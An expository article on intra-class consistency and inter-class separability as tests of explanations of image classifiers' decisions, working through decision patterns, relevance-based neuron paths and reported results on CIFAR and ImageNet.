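# Intra-class consistency and inter-class separability as tests of explanations of a classifier's decisions

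## What the two tests ask of an explanation

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs or card transactions into fraudulent and legitimate ones. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and contain too many internal numbers for anyone to read the reasons for a decision directly from them. Researchers therefore build explanations of single decisions, and they often use two tests to tell good explanations from bad ones. Intra-class consistency is how similar the explanations are for inputs of the same class. Inter-class separability is how distinguishable the explanations of different classes are. *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies both as reliability checks, along with a check of faithfulness, which is the degree to which an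 explanation identifies what the model actually used.

### From a picture to a comparable explanation

The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In convolutional networks, which are common in image work, a layer's output is divided into channels. A channel is the grid of numbers that one learned filter produces as it passes over the picture, and the numbers are large where the filter's pattern occurs. One channel may respond to pointed ears and another to fur, but many respond to patterns that have no common name. Finally, the network computes a score for every class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score.

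A model's decision logic is the internal computation that leads from an input to the predicted class. A heatmap over the pixels marks the regions of the input that mattered to the decision, while an internal explanation describes part of that computation, such as how much each channel added to a class's score or which neurons (the single units of a layer) contributed most. The target class is the class whose score the explanation accounts for, and it may be the true class, the predicted class or some fixed class. Both tests require an explanation representation, which is a form of the explanation that can be compared with others, such as a vector, a set, a path or a graph.

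Suppose a network ends in three channels, and an explanation splits each picture's score for its own class into three contributions:

| Picture | Score for its own class | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog A | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Dog B | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The two cats have nearly the same profile, and so do the two dogs, which is high intra-class consistency. The cats' profiles emphasize channel 1 and the dogs' emphasize channel 3, which is high inter-class separability. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A method that returned (2, 1, 2) for every picture would be perfectly consistent but would not separate the classes at all. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, similarly notes that a method that finds the same concept in every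 input scores very well on consistency but is unlikely to be correct. A method that gave each picture a profile unlike any other would separate cats from dogs, but it would also separate the two cats from each other.

### Why recurrence might count as evidence

Cat A's score of 5 can be split into 4 + 1 + 0, 2 + 1 + 2, or 100 − 60 − 35. Because infinitely many splits add up to 5, a correct sum is weak evidence that the parts correspond to anything in the network.

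Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, state this worry about a particular kind of split. Their example is the sentence "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. The split gives such a pair an effect of its own, which disappears if either word is masked, that is, replaced by a neutral baseline value. Write $v$ for the network's score with only the listed words left in place. For two words $a$ and $b$ the effects are

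- $v(\varnothing)$ for no words at all,
- $v(a) - v(\varnothing)$ and $v(b) - v(\varnothing)$ for the single words,
- $v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$ for the pair.

The effects add up to $v(a,b)$, the score for the full input, because all the other terms cancel. The same cancellation works for any number of words and any function $v$, including a network that has learned nothing. Li and Zhang therefore warn that the effects may be "just a mathematical transformation" and not a record of concepts that the network has learned.

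They propose four signs that would count against this. A few effects should account for most of the score; the same effects should recur across inputs of one category; they should recur across different networks trained for the same task; and a given effect should consistently push towards, or away from, the same category. The second sign is a form of intra-class consistency. The fourth is more loosely related to inter-class separability, because it concerns the direction of an effect and doesn't compare the explanations of two classes.

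The argument from recurrence is that a large overlap between explanations is unlikely to be a coincidence. Ten input variables have 1,024 possible subsets. If an arbitrary procedure picked fifty of them at random for each input, two inputs would share only two or three on average. A much larger overlap among pictures of cats needs some cause, and a computation that the network repeats for cats is an obvious candidate, but the explanation method itself could also produce the overlap. For example, a rule that credited channel 1 with the whole score for every cat, and channel 3 for every dog, would pass both tests perfectly without using any information about the network's internal computation.

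Set out as premises, the argument behind the tests runs:

1. The model treats inputs of one class alike: it reaches the class by much the same internal computation each time.
2. The model treats different classes differently: it reaches them by different computations.
3. So a true explanation, one that reports the decision logic, will be similar within a class and different between classes.

If both premises hold and an explanation fails, something is wrong with the explanation or with the way of measuring similarity. Researchers mostly want to conclude that an explanation is true because it passes, but a pass alone doesn't show this. They also need the premise that false explanations would usually fail, and the made-up rule about channels 1 and 3 shows that this can't be taken for granted. Later sections test each premise.

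For one type of explanation, logic alone guarantees separation between classes. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) treats an explanation as a partial list of feature values that suffices for the class. If "retractable claws" sufficed for cat and "floppy ears" for dog, the classifier would have to call an animal with both a cat and a dog. So explanations of two different classes must contradict each other somewhere. Channel contributions carry no such guarantee, because two classes can draw on the same channel, as the cats and dogs in the table both do with channel 2.

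### Honegger's axioms

An early version of the tests appears in a master's thesis. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, wanted a way to compare explanation methods without asking human subjects, and proposed three axioms for any method that assigns importance values to input features:

- **Identity:** identical inputs must have identical explanations.
- **Separability:** inputs that are not identical must not have identical explanations.
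- **Stability:** similar inputs must have similar explanations.

The names are misleading to readers who know the class tests, because Honegger's separability applies regardless of class. Two transactions that a model calls fraudulent must still have explanations whose weights differ at least slightly. Cat A and Cat B in the table satisfy this, with 4 and 5 for channel 1. Taken strictly, the axiom rules out perfect intra-class consistency. It also needs an exception for differences that the model ignores. If two transactions differ only in the day's weather, and the model ignores the weather, their explanations should be the same. Honegger deals with this by assuming that the model has no more degrees of freedom than its prediction function requires.

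The class tests descend from the stability axiom, in the form it takes for classification. When a model predicts a number, such as a house price, Honegger asks whether inputs that lie close together also have explanations that lie close together, and measures this with a rank correlation. When a model predicts a class, similarity of inputs drops out and the predicted class takes its place. If $p$ is the model's prediction, $c$ the cluster to which an explanation belongs and $\varepsilon_a$ the explanation of input $x_a$, the axiom reads

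$$p(x_a) = \lambda_i = p(x_b) \;\Rightarrow\; c(\varepsilon_a) = \bar{c}_i = c(\varepsilon_b).$$

Two inputs with the same predicted class $\lambda_i$ must have explanations in the same cluster $\bar{c}_i$, the cluster for that class. To check this, one clusters the explanations by similarity, without using the predictions, and compares the clusters with the predicted classes. In fraud detection, the explanations of fraud predictions should form one cluster and the remaining explanations another. Honegger scores the match with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of members two groups share divided by the number in their union. If a model calls 100 transactions fraudulent, and the "fraud" cluster holds the explanations of 90 of them and of 10 other transactions, the overlap is 90, the union is 110 and the similarity is about 0.82.

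That single number mixes the two modern tests. The ten missing fraud cases are a failure of consistency, and the ten strays are a failure of separability. The number also depends heavily on the clustering algorithm, as Honegger points out. It is based on the predicted class, whereas Deng and colleagues group inputs by their true class. This choice matters whenever the model misclassifies an input. If the network classifies a dog as a cat, the explanation should be cat-like under the first premise, so grouping by prediction seems to fit the argument better.

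Honegger based the axioms on human intuition about what explanations should be like. They are necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be interpretable. They work better as matters of degree than as pass-or-fail tests. For example, a method might satisfy one axiom in 95% of cases and another in 90%.

### Where current reviews file the tests

Dembinsky and colleagues have since collected 362 publications that introduce a measure of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups under seven aims: brevity, plausibility to humans, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Of Honegger's three axioms, identity falls under consistency, and stability falls under continuity, the aim that similar cases should have similar explanations. Separability falls mainly under plausibility, because people expect different inputs to have different explanations, and is only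 partly linked to fidelity.

Fidelity is the aim that an explanation should reflect the model's true reasoning, and Dembinsky and colleagues call it the foundation of the whole evaluation. In their scheme, the most extensive current one, the measures that preceded the class tests are not chiefly measures of fidelity, but a closely related one is. It takes an explanation, finds other inputs with the same or nearly the same explanation, and counts how many received the same prediction. If an input classified as a cat and another classified as a dog share an explanation, that explanation cannot be enough to account for either prediction. This measure tests separability in reverse, by starting from matching explanations and comparing the predictions, and it is probably the best argument for treating a separability failure as more than an aesthetic flaw.

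An earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), has a category called target discriminativeness that fits inter-class separability more directly. It covers whether a second classifier or a clustering method can recover the right class from the explanation alone. *Learning by Self-Explaining* (2023) measures this by fitting a simple linear model to explanations and their true classes, then recording its accuracy on held-out explanations.

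### Other things called consistency and separability

Dembinsky and colleagues use "consistency" to mean that a method returns the same explanation when it is run again on the same input and model. Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP can return different explanations because they estimate a feature's importance partly by random sampling. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) study the same kind of variation in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, but use the word "separability". They run each method 50 times on one input, which gives every feature a spread of importance scores, and then measure how little the spreads of different features overlap. This separability is between the features in one explanation, not between classes, and users can judge from it how far down the ranking to trust the order.

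Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, use "consistency" and "separability" to describe agreement between retrained models. They trained the same network several times, changing only things that should not matter, such as the random seed or the order of the training examples. Then they fitted a simple classifier to tell which of two networks an explanation came from. If its accuracy is $M$, the separability of the two networks is $2\,|M - 0.5|$, and consistency is 1 minus the average separability over all pairs. High separability is therefore undesirable here, unlike in the class tests. Neural networks averaged only about 33% consistency, compared with 94% for kernel methods, an older family of models.

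It is doubtful that explanations of retrained models ought to agree. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the demand because two models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) goes further, proving that explanations agree less between families of models than within a family, and that more data does not close the gap. The paper labels the two levels of agreement with the subscripts "intra" and "inter", but its classes are families of models, not the labels a classifier predicts.

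Stability under small input changes is more similar to intra-class consistency. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, take all inputs within some radius of a given input that have the same model output, and record the largest distance between their explanations and the given input's explanation. Intra-class consistency also compares inputs with the same predicted class, but it doesn't require them to be close together. This makes it a far stronger test, since a black cat on snow and a ginger kitten in a basket should have similar explanations if the model classifies both as cats, even though their pixels are very different. The two tests are more alike if closeness isn't measured in pixels. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that inputs which look alike, or are numerically close, need not be similar according to what the model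 has learned. Sharing a predicted class is one crude way for inputs to be similar in that sense.

The last similar test keeps the input fixed and changes the target class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the explanation of the "cat" score should differ from the explanation of the "dog" score. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, ran this check on widely used saliency methods, which mark the input features that seem to matter, and found that many produce nearly identical explanations regardless of the target class. Such a method could still do well on inter-class separability, because that test compares cat pictures explained as cats with dog pictures explained as dogs. The picture and the target class change together, so the difference between the pictures may be enough to make the explanations differ.

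## Testing channel contributions

Deng and colleagues try to explain why image classifiers do worse on new pictures than on their training pictures. They propose that a network's decision logic for a class is stable across training pictures but drifts on new ones, and that a larger drift accompanies a larger loss of performance. To measure this drift, they need a way to represent explanations, and they use the tests to argue that theirs is reliable enough.

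### Building a decision pattern

Their representation, the decision pattern, is a vector of each channel's contribution to the target-class score. It has 64 entries for a small ResNet, 512 for VGG16 and 1,536 for their version of GoogLeNet. All three are well-known convolutional network designs.

The computation starts from the activation maps, the grids of numbers that the channels produce. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ for the number of positions in the grid. Global average pooling replaces each grid by its mean:

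$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

These means alone make up the activation pattern, which Deng and colleagues use as their baseline. It records how active each channel is, but not which class that activity supports. For that they borrow a weight from a method for drawing heatmaps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class score $g_c$, which is the rate at which the score rises as an activation rises, and average it over the channel's positions:

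$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial g_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The decision pattern multiplies the two numbers for every channel:

$$p^c_k = \alpha^c_k \, F_k$$

For example, suppose the three channels of Cat A from the first section each have a grid of only four positions, and the network multiplies each pooled activation by a learned weight and adds the products.

| Cat A | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
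|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the four positions | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| Pooled activation | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight for "cat" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to "cat" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight for "dog" | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution to "dog" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cat score is 5 and the dog score is 3, so the network predicts "cat". The decision pattern for "cat" is (4, 1, 0).

The table uses the learned weights, which differ from the gradient weights by a constant factor. Raising one activation by 1 raises the pooled value by $1/Z$, so the averaged gradient is the learned weight divided by $Z$, as Selvaraju and colleagues show in an appendix. Applied as written, the formula would give Cat A the contributions 1, 0.25 and 0, a quarter of those in the table. Summing the gradients instead of averaging them gives the values in the table. The factor is the same for every channel,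 so it doesn't affect comparisons of direction, which are the ones that matter below.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had earlier studied networks that end in this way and used the same products to draw a heatmap. Its value at each position is the sum of the weighted activations over the channels. For Cat A, the values are 2.25, 1.75, 0.75 and 0.25, which again total 5. If the cat were in the opposite corner of the picture and the activations simply moved with it, the heatmap would change but the decision pattern would not. Pictures of cats in different places can therefore have the same decision pattern, which helps with intra-class consistency.

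### Contributions that add up to the score

Deng and colleagues' check of faithfulness is that the contributions add up approximately to the class score.

ResNet and GoogLeNet pass the pooled activations straight to a linear output layer, as in the example, so the sum is exact for them, apart from a constant that the layer may add to each class's score. But this follows from the algebra alone, as it does for the sum of Li and Zhang's word effects. The better argument for the decision pattern is that its entries are the numbers that the output layer adds together, so it accurately describes the network's last step. It doesn't show how the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, produced the activations.

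The standard VGG16 has several more layers between the last activation maps and the scores, so the sum is approximate there. The gradient describes how the score responds to small changes around the current activations, and the response to larger changes may differ. Averaging the gradient adds a further error. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a single average treats all positions alike, which works poorly when the evidence for a class is in one part of the image. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 at one of its four positions and 0 elsewhere, and the score responds only to that position, with a gradient of 1. The channel adds about 4 to the score, but its pooled activation and summed gradient are both 1, so its contribution in the decision pattern is 1.

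*DICE* (2021) had already used the product of weight and activation to detect inputs unlike the training data. It averages this product over the training data for every unit and class, then computes the scores from only the weights with the largest averages. This improved detection and preserved accuracy on familiar inputs. The result is some evidence, independent of the class tests, that classification at the output layer depends on the contributions that are large on average.

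### Scoring the two class tests

Both scores use the cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a class $c$ with $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, intra-class consistency is the mean cosine over all pairs:

$$\text{consistency}(c) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos\big(p^c(x_i),\, p^c(x_j)\big)$$

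For the comparison between classes, Deng and colleagues scale every decision pattern to length 1 and average the patterns of each class into one vector $\bar{p}^c$. Inter-class confusability is the cosine between this average and that of the most similar other class:

$$\text{confusability}(c) = \max_{c' \neq c} \cos\big(\bar{p}^c,\, \bar{p}^{c'}\big)$$

A low value means high separability. The score depends only on the closest other class, so a class that resembles just one other gets a poor result even if it is far from the rest.

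With suitable pooled activations, the weights in the example produce the contributions that the first section gave for all four pictures:

| Picture | Activation pattern | Decision pattern for its own class |
|---|---|---|
| Cat A | (2, 1, 0.5) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Cat B | (2.5, 1, 1) | (5, 1, 0) |
| Dog A | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 4) |
| Dog B | (2, 1, 2.5) | (1, 1, 5) |

The decision patterns have a consistency of more than 0.99 for cats and 0.98 for dogs, and a confusability of 0.14. For the activation patterns, the consistencies are 0.99 and 0.80, and the confusability is 0.67. Dog B accounts for much of the difference. It activates channel 1 as strongly as Cat A does, and only the decision pattern applies the dog weights, which halve that activation and double the one in channel 3.

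The target class is always the true class, so when the network mistakes a dog for a cat, the decision pattern breaks down the dog score into channel contributions, not the cat score that determined the prediction. The true label also determines which weights enter the pattern, so some of the separation between classes may come from the weights alone. A later section discusses this problem.

### Results on four image collections

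Deng and colleagues ran the tests on versions of VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet with four standard sets of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain very small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and the full ImageNet has 1,000. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, decision patterns had a consistency of 0.973 and a confusability of 0.109, compared with 0.894 and 0.542 for activation patterns. A confusability of 0.109 means that the average decision pattern of a typical class was about 84 degrees from that of the closest other class.

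The results for the other two designs were:

| Network and data | Consistency, decision | Consistency, activation | Confusability, decision | Confusability, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.989 | 0.976 | 0.259 | 0.422 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.577 | 0.612 |
| VGG16, TinyImageNet | 0.845 | 0.586 | 0.492 | 0.463 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.835 | 0.722 | 0.415 | 0.520 |
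| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.956 | 0.926 | 0.189 | 0.394 |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.980 | 0.917 | 0.268 | 0.470 |
| GoogLeNet, TinyImageNet | 0.934 | 0.823 | 0.377 | 0.652 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.929 | 0.810 | 0.381 | 0.664 |

On GoogLeNet, decision patterns score better than activation patterns in every comparison, usually by a wide margin on confusability. Deng and colleagues conclude that decision patterns form a cohesive and well-separated space, whereas activation patterns do not. They also note that a few channels supply most of the contribution, especially in GoogLeNet, and that pictures of the same class have similar patterns even when the pictures look very different.

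The VGG16 results fit that conclusion less well. On the two CIFAR collections, activation patterns reach consistencies of 0.976 and 0.970. These patterns involve no class weights and are not meant to explain a particular score, yet they would pass almost any consistency threshold that decision patterns pass. A value near 0.97 is therefore weak evidence that a representation captures decision logic. The gap between the two kinds of pattern is more informative, and here it is about 0.01 or 0.02.

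Separability also depends heavily on the network and the data. On CIFAR-100, decision patterns have a confusability of 0.577 with VGG16 and 0.548 with ResNet, but only 0.268 with GoogLeNet. The ResNet figure is five times as high as on CIFAR-10. One possible reason for the increase is that CIFAR-100 contains closely related classes, such as oak and maple trees, which a network might well recognize by many of the same channels. In that case, the high confusability would reflect how the network actually works, rather than a defect in the explanation.

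On TinyImageNet with VGG16, which representation is better depends on the test. Activation patterns separate the classes slightly better, at 0.463 against 0.492 (lower is better), but decision patterns have their largest lead in consistency, at 0.845 against 0.586. The argument for the tests doesn't establish how to weigh consistency against separability. The 0.463 may also overstate how well activation patterns separate the classes, because it compares class averages and ignores how widely individual patterns scatter around them.

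### From class averages to generalization

Having argued that each class has a characteristic decision pattern, Deng and colleagues measure how far a test input departs from it. The decision pattern shift is

$$\text{DPS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(p^c(x),\, \bar{p}^c\big),$$

where $c$ is the true class of $x$ and the average comes from the training pictures. They compare this with the generalization gap, which is the loss on the test input minus the average loss on training inputs of its class. The loss is $-\log P_c$, where $P_c$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

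They give a mathematical reason to expect a linear relation. Let $d$ be the difference between the input's true-class score and the average score for its class in training, and let $\bar{P}_c$ be the probability that corresponds to the average score. With the scores of all other classes held fixed, the loss is approximately

$$-\log \bar{P}_c - (1-\bar{P}_c)\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{P}_c(1-\bar{P}_c)\,d^2.$$

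Since scores are approximately sums of contributions, $d$ is approximately the sum of the differences between the input's contributions and the average contributions. The squared term is at most $0.125\,d^2$, so Deng and colleagues argue that the linear term dominates when $d$ is modest. Dividing one term by the other shows that the linear term is larger only while $|d| < 2/\bar{P}_c$, which is about 2 for a class the network has learned well.

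The derivation also links the shift to the loss only loosely, because it concerns the sum of the contributions, whereas the shift concerns their direction. If all of Cat A's contributions shrank to a tenth, its cat score would fall from 5 to 0.5, but the shift would not change. The other classes' scores are also not fixed in practice. For example, a test cat with pooled activations (2, 1, 4) has contributions to "cat" of (4, 1, 0), the same as Cat A's, so its shift is almost zero. But channel 3 raises its dog score to 10, and the network confidently classifies it as a dog. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that direction and sum are different quantities, and say that the two usually rise together in their experiments. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether the shift predicts the gap.

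The expected linear relationship mostly held in the experiments. The Pearson correlation, which equals 1 when all points lie exactly on a rising line, was at least 0.78 for individual test inputs across the networks and image collections. ImageNet was reduced to 50 classes to save computation. Deng and colleagues also found strong correlations when they averaged over classes and over whole collections, and nearly all of the values exceeded 0.8.

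They then tracked the spread of shifts in VGG16 as conditions worsened. For CIFAR-10 classes on which test accuracy was within 3 points of training accuracy, most shifts were close to zero. Artificial snow, blur and loss of contrast cut accuracy by roughly 25%, 50% and 70%, and moved the shifts of more and more inputs away from zero. Images from another dataset, STL-10, cut accuracy by less than 20% and produced shifts much like those of ordinary test images, so unfamiliar data did not cause a large shift by itself. A network that had learned to recognise digits by their colour produced several separate clusters of shifts, which a later section discusses.

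The method depends on intra-class consistency, because a class average is a useful reference only if most members of the class resemble it. Deng and colleagues tested this by giving some training pictures wrong labels. With VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the correlation for individual inputs fell from 0.930 to 0.855 when 20% of the labels were wrong, and fell further at 40%. They attribute the drop to noisy labels making a class's patterns inconsistent, or splitting them into several groups, so that distance from the average no longer indicates a failure. The drop is in the direction they expected, though a correlation of 0.855 is still strong.

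### Activation patterns predict the gap about as well

Deng and colleagues repeated the analysis with the shift in activation patterns and found overall correlations with the generalization gap comparable to those for decision patterns. This weakens the link between the tests and the generalization result. Decision patterns mostly did better on the tests, so if good test scores made a representation useful for predicting generalization, decision patterns should also have predicted the gap better.

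They reply that the overall correlation hides a difference. In the comparison they present, nearly 40% of correctly classified test inputs had a large shift in activation pattern but a small shift in decision pattern. They regard these activation shifts as harmless changes in representation that the class weights filter out. This is plausible, since a channel with almost no weight for a class can vary freely without affecting that class's score. But the comparison uses VGG16 on TinyImageNet, where activation patterns have a consistency of only 0.586. When members of a class vary that much, many ordinary inputs will be far from the class average, so the 40% partly restates the consistency result.

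Deng and colleagues suggest, among other applications, using the shift as a warning of poor generalization. This use is limited in practice because calculating the shift requires the true class, and anyone who knows the true class can calculate the loss directly. Using the predicted class instead would remove the need for labels, but it could hide the worst errors. The test cat that the network classified as a dog has dog contributions of (1, 1, 8). Their cosine with the average dog pattern is about 0.995, so the picture would appear to be a typical dog.

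In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to predict generalization from internal computation without labels. They work with vision transformers, a newer type of image network that Deng and colleagues leave to future work. They extract circuits instead of channel contributions. A circuit is a set of internal components and the causal connections between them. One of their measures, the Circuit Shift Score, monitors how well a deployed model performs on changed data. It correlated with actual performance 34.1% better on average than existing label-free measures did. Another measure, for choosing between models before deployment, improved on existing measures by 13.4%.

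*Circuit Condensation* (2026) applies the idea to language models by testing whether a circuit can identify the inputs on which the full model errs. It ranks inputs by the circuit's margin, meaning how strongly the circuit favours the correct answer over the alternatives. A random ranking would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Circuits from models trained further to concentrate a behaviour in few connections had a median score of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for equally small circuits from the original models. The full model's own margin would score 1, because it determines which inputs count as errors.

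## Testing neuron paths and feature interactions

A decision pattern assigns a number to every channel in one layer. Many other explanations are sets of the neurons, connections or input features that mattered most. Both class tests still apply to sets, but similarity depends on how many members two sets share.

### Critical decision paths

In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) borrowed the idea of a path from software testing, where testers look for inputs that send a program down as many of its branches as possible. A neural network has no visible branches, so they looked for the neurons in each layer that carry most of the relevance for a prediction, and called these the critical decision path. They judge a set of test inputs by how varied the resulting paths are. This makes sense only if paths reflect decision logic, so they compared paths within and between classes.

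The relevance comes from an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network:

1. It gives the output neuron of the predicted class a relevance equal to that class's score.
2. It divides this relevance among the neurons in the layer before, according to how much each one contributed.
3. For each of those neurons it adds up the shares from the layer above, then divides the total in the same way, until it reaches the input.

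If $R_i^l$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and $g(x)$ is the score, every layer adds up to the same total:

$$\sum_i R_i^l = g(x)$$

Cat A has a cat score of 5. In the simplest version of relevance propagation, a neuron's share is proportional to its activation times its weight, so the three channels have relevances of 4, 1 and 0, the same numbers as in the decision pattern. Suppose that channel 1 gets three quarters of its value from neuron P in the previous layer and one quarter from neuron Q, and that channel 2 gets all of its value from Q. Then P has a relevance of 3 and Q has 1 + 1 = 2, which again total 5. Relevance propagation therefore also breaks down the score in layers that the decision pattern leaves out. The totals match by construction, as they do for Li and Zhang's word effects.

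To build the path, Xie and colleagues rank the neurons of each layer by relevance and keep them, highest first, until together they carry more than a share $\alpha$ of the score. The set $s_l$ of neurons kept in layer $l$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j \in s_l} R_j^l > \alpha \, g(x), \qquad R_j^l > 0 \text{ for every } j \in s_l.$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$, the neurons kept for Cat A must carry more than 3.5. Channel 1 is enough, but the previous layer needs both P and Q, so the path is {P, Q} followed by {1}. The path lists only these sets, not which neurons feed which.

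The similarity of two paths is their Jaccard similarity in each layer, averaged over the $L$ layers:

$$\text{sim}(x, x') = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l} \frac{|s_l^x \cap s_l^{x'}|}{|s_l^x \cup s_l^{x'}|}$$

If Cat B's path were {P} followed by {1}, the two cats would have overlaps of 0.5 and 1, and a similarity of 0.75, because all layers count equally. Early layers of image networks tend to respond to edges and textures found in pictures of every class, so including these layers probably makes the classes look more alike.

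### Similarity within and between classes

Xie and colleagues took 100 inputs from each class that the network had classified correctly, and averaged the similarity over pairs from the same class and over pairs from different classes. They did this for five networks and four values of $\alpha$. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. "ImageNet" refers only to its first ten classes, so every comparison involves ten classes. The width is the average percentage of a layer's neurons that the path contains. In the other columns, the first figure is the similarity within classes and the second is the similarity between classes, both in percent.

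| Network and data | Width, from α = 0.7 to α = 1 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 9.3 to 33.3 | 57.7 / 34.7 | 62.8 / 39.1 | 67.6 / 45.3 | 74.5 / 56.3 |
| Twelve-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9 to 63.4 | 48.6 / 23.2 | 56.5 / 41.8 | 64.4 / 38.0 | 86.5 / 62.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10.2 to 33.8 | 86.5 / 22.2 | 60.9 / 26.0 | 67.1 / 32.0 | 78.3 / 56.1 |
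| AlexNet, SVHN | 23.0 to 64.6 | 47.8 / 30.0 | 54.5 / 36.5 | 63.2 / 46.1 | 78.3 / 75.4 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 41.1 to 98.8 | 54.9 / 32.2 | 60.8 / 41.6 | 70.9 / 55.8 | 99.9 / 97.9 |

Paths are more similar within classes than between them in all twenty comparisons. With the MNIST network at $\alpha = 0.7$, for example, similarity is 57.7% within classes and 34.7% between them. These results support both premises of the argument for the tests, at least for inputs that the network classifies correctly.

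The most impressive result, 86.5% similarity within classes for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.7$, is also the least trustworthy. Similarity within classes drops to 60.9% at the next value of $\alpha$, where the path is only slightly wider, but rises with $\alpha$ everywhere else. The figure 86.5 also appears for the twelve-layer network at $\alpha = 1$, so it may be a copying error. The 41.8% similarity between classes for the twelve-layer network is also out of line with neighbouring values.

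Ten classes are also easy to separate. Decision patterns separated 100 classes less well than ten, and Xie and colleagues' table doesn't show whether the separability of paths would drop less. The similarity between classes is an average over all other classes, so one pair of classes with nearly identical paths would hardly affect it.

### Why wide paths lose separability

As $\alpha$ rises, paths become more similar between classes as well as within them, so the greater similarity within classes is not necessarily an improvement. For VGG16 on ImageNet at $\alpha = 1$, similarity is 99.9% within classes and 97.9% between them. The path then contains 98.8% of the neurons, so it hardly distinguishes one decision from another.

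Nearly all of that 97.9% follows from the sizes of the paths. If two paths contain fractions $a$ and $b$ of a layer's neurons, they share at least $a + b - 1$ of the layer. Their union cannot be larger than the whole layer, so their Jaccard similarity is also at least $a + b - 1$. Two paths that each contain 98.8% of the neurons therefore have a similarity of at least 97.6%, whatever the network has learned.

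In AlexNet at $\alpha = 1$, the high similarity between classes has a different cause. The paths contain 64.6% of the neurons, so by the same calculation their similarity must be at least about 29%, but it is 75.4%. This fits Xie and colleagues' explanation that a wide path includes neurons that aren't critical to the decision and that also appear in the paths of other classes. The difference between similarity within and between classes shrinks from 17.8 points at $\alpha = 0.7$ to 2.9 points at $\alpha = 1$.

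Choosing $\alpha$ by consistency alone would lead to the widest path, which is the least informative. But a path that is too narrow leaves out neurons that the decision depends on. Xie and colleagues chose values between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the network, by masking neurons on the path and neurons off it, and by preferring narrow paths. They didn't tune $\alpha$ directly to the class similarities, which makes those similarities somewhat better evidence.

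The average within a class can hide several distinct groups of paths. In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) found that four paths through a digit network, corresponding to four writing styles, covered 97.3% of the zeros. *Cluster Paths* (2025) similarly groups photographs of faces by path.

### Effective paths and look-alike classes

An earlier method, from *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019), tracks connections as well as neurons. It starts from the predicted class and finds the smallest set of incoming connections that supplies at least a share $\theta$ of the class's score. It then repeats this for each neuron those connections come from, back to the input. With $\theta = 0.5$, the paper's usual setting, Cat A's effective path runs from "cat" to channel 1, which supplies 4 of the 5 points, and then to P, which supplies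 three quarters of channel 1's value. Q's contribution through channel 2 doesn't count, because channel 2 isn't on the path.

Qiu and colleagues merged the effective paths of all correctly classified training images of a class into one class path, and compared the class paths of the ten digits in LeNet, a small early convolutional network. The Jaccard similarity between two digits' class paths averaged a little under 0.5. Digit 1 was the most distinctive, at about 0.35 on average, and digits 5 and 8 were the most alike, at 0.60. Qiu and colleagues call this difference between class paths path specialization, and suggest that it reflects how similar the digits look. The amount of specialization is easy to overstate, because two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 share two thirds of their members.

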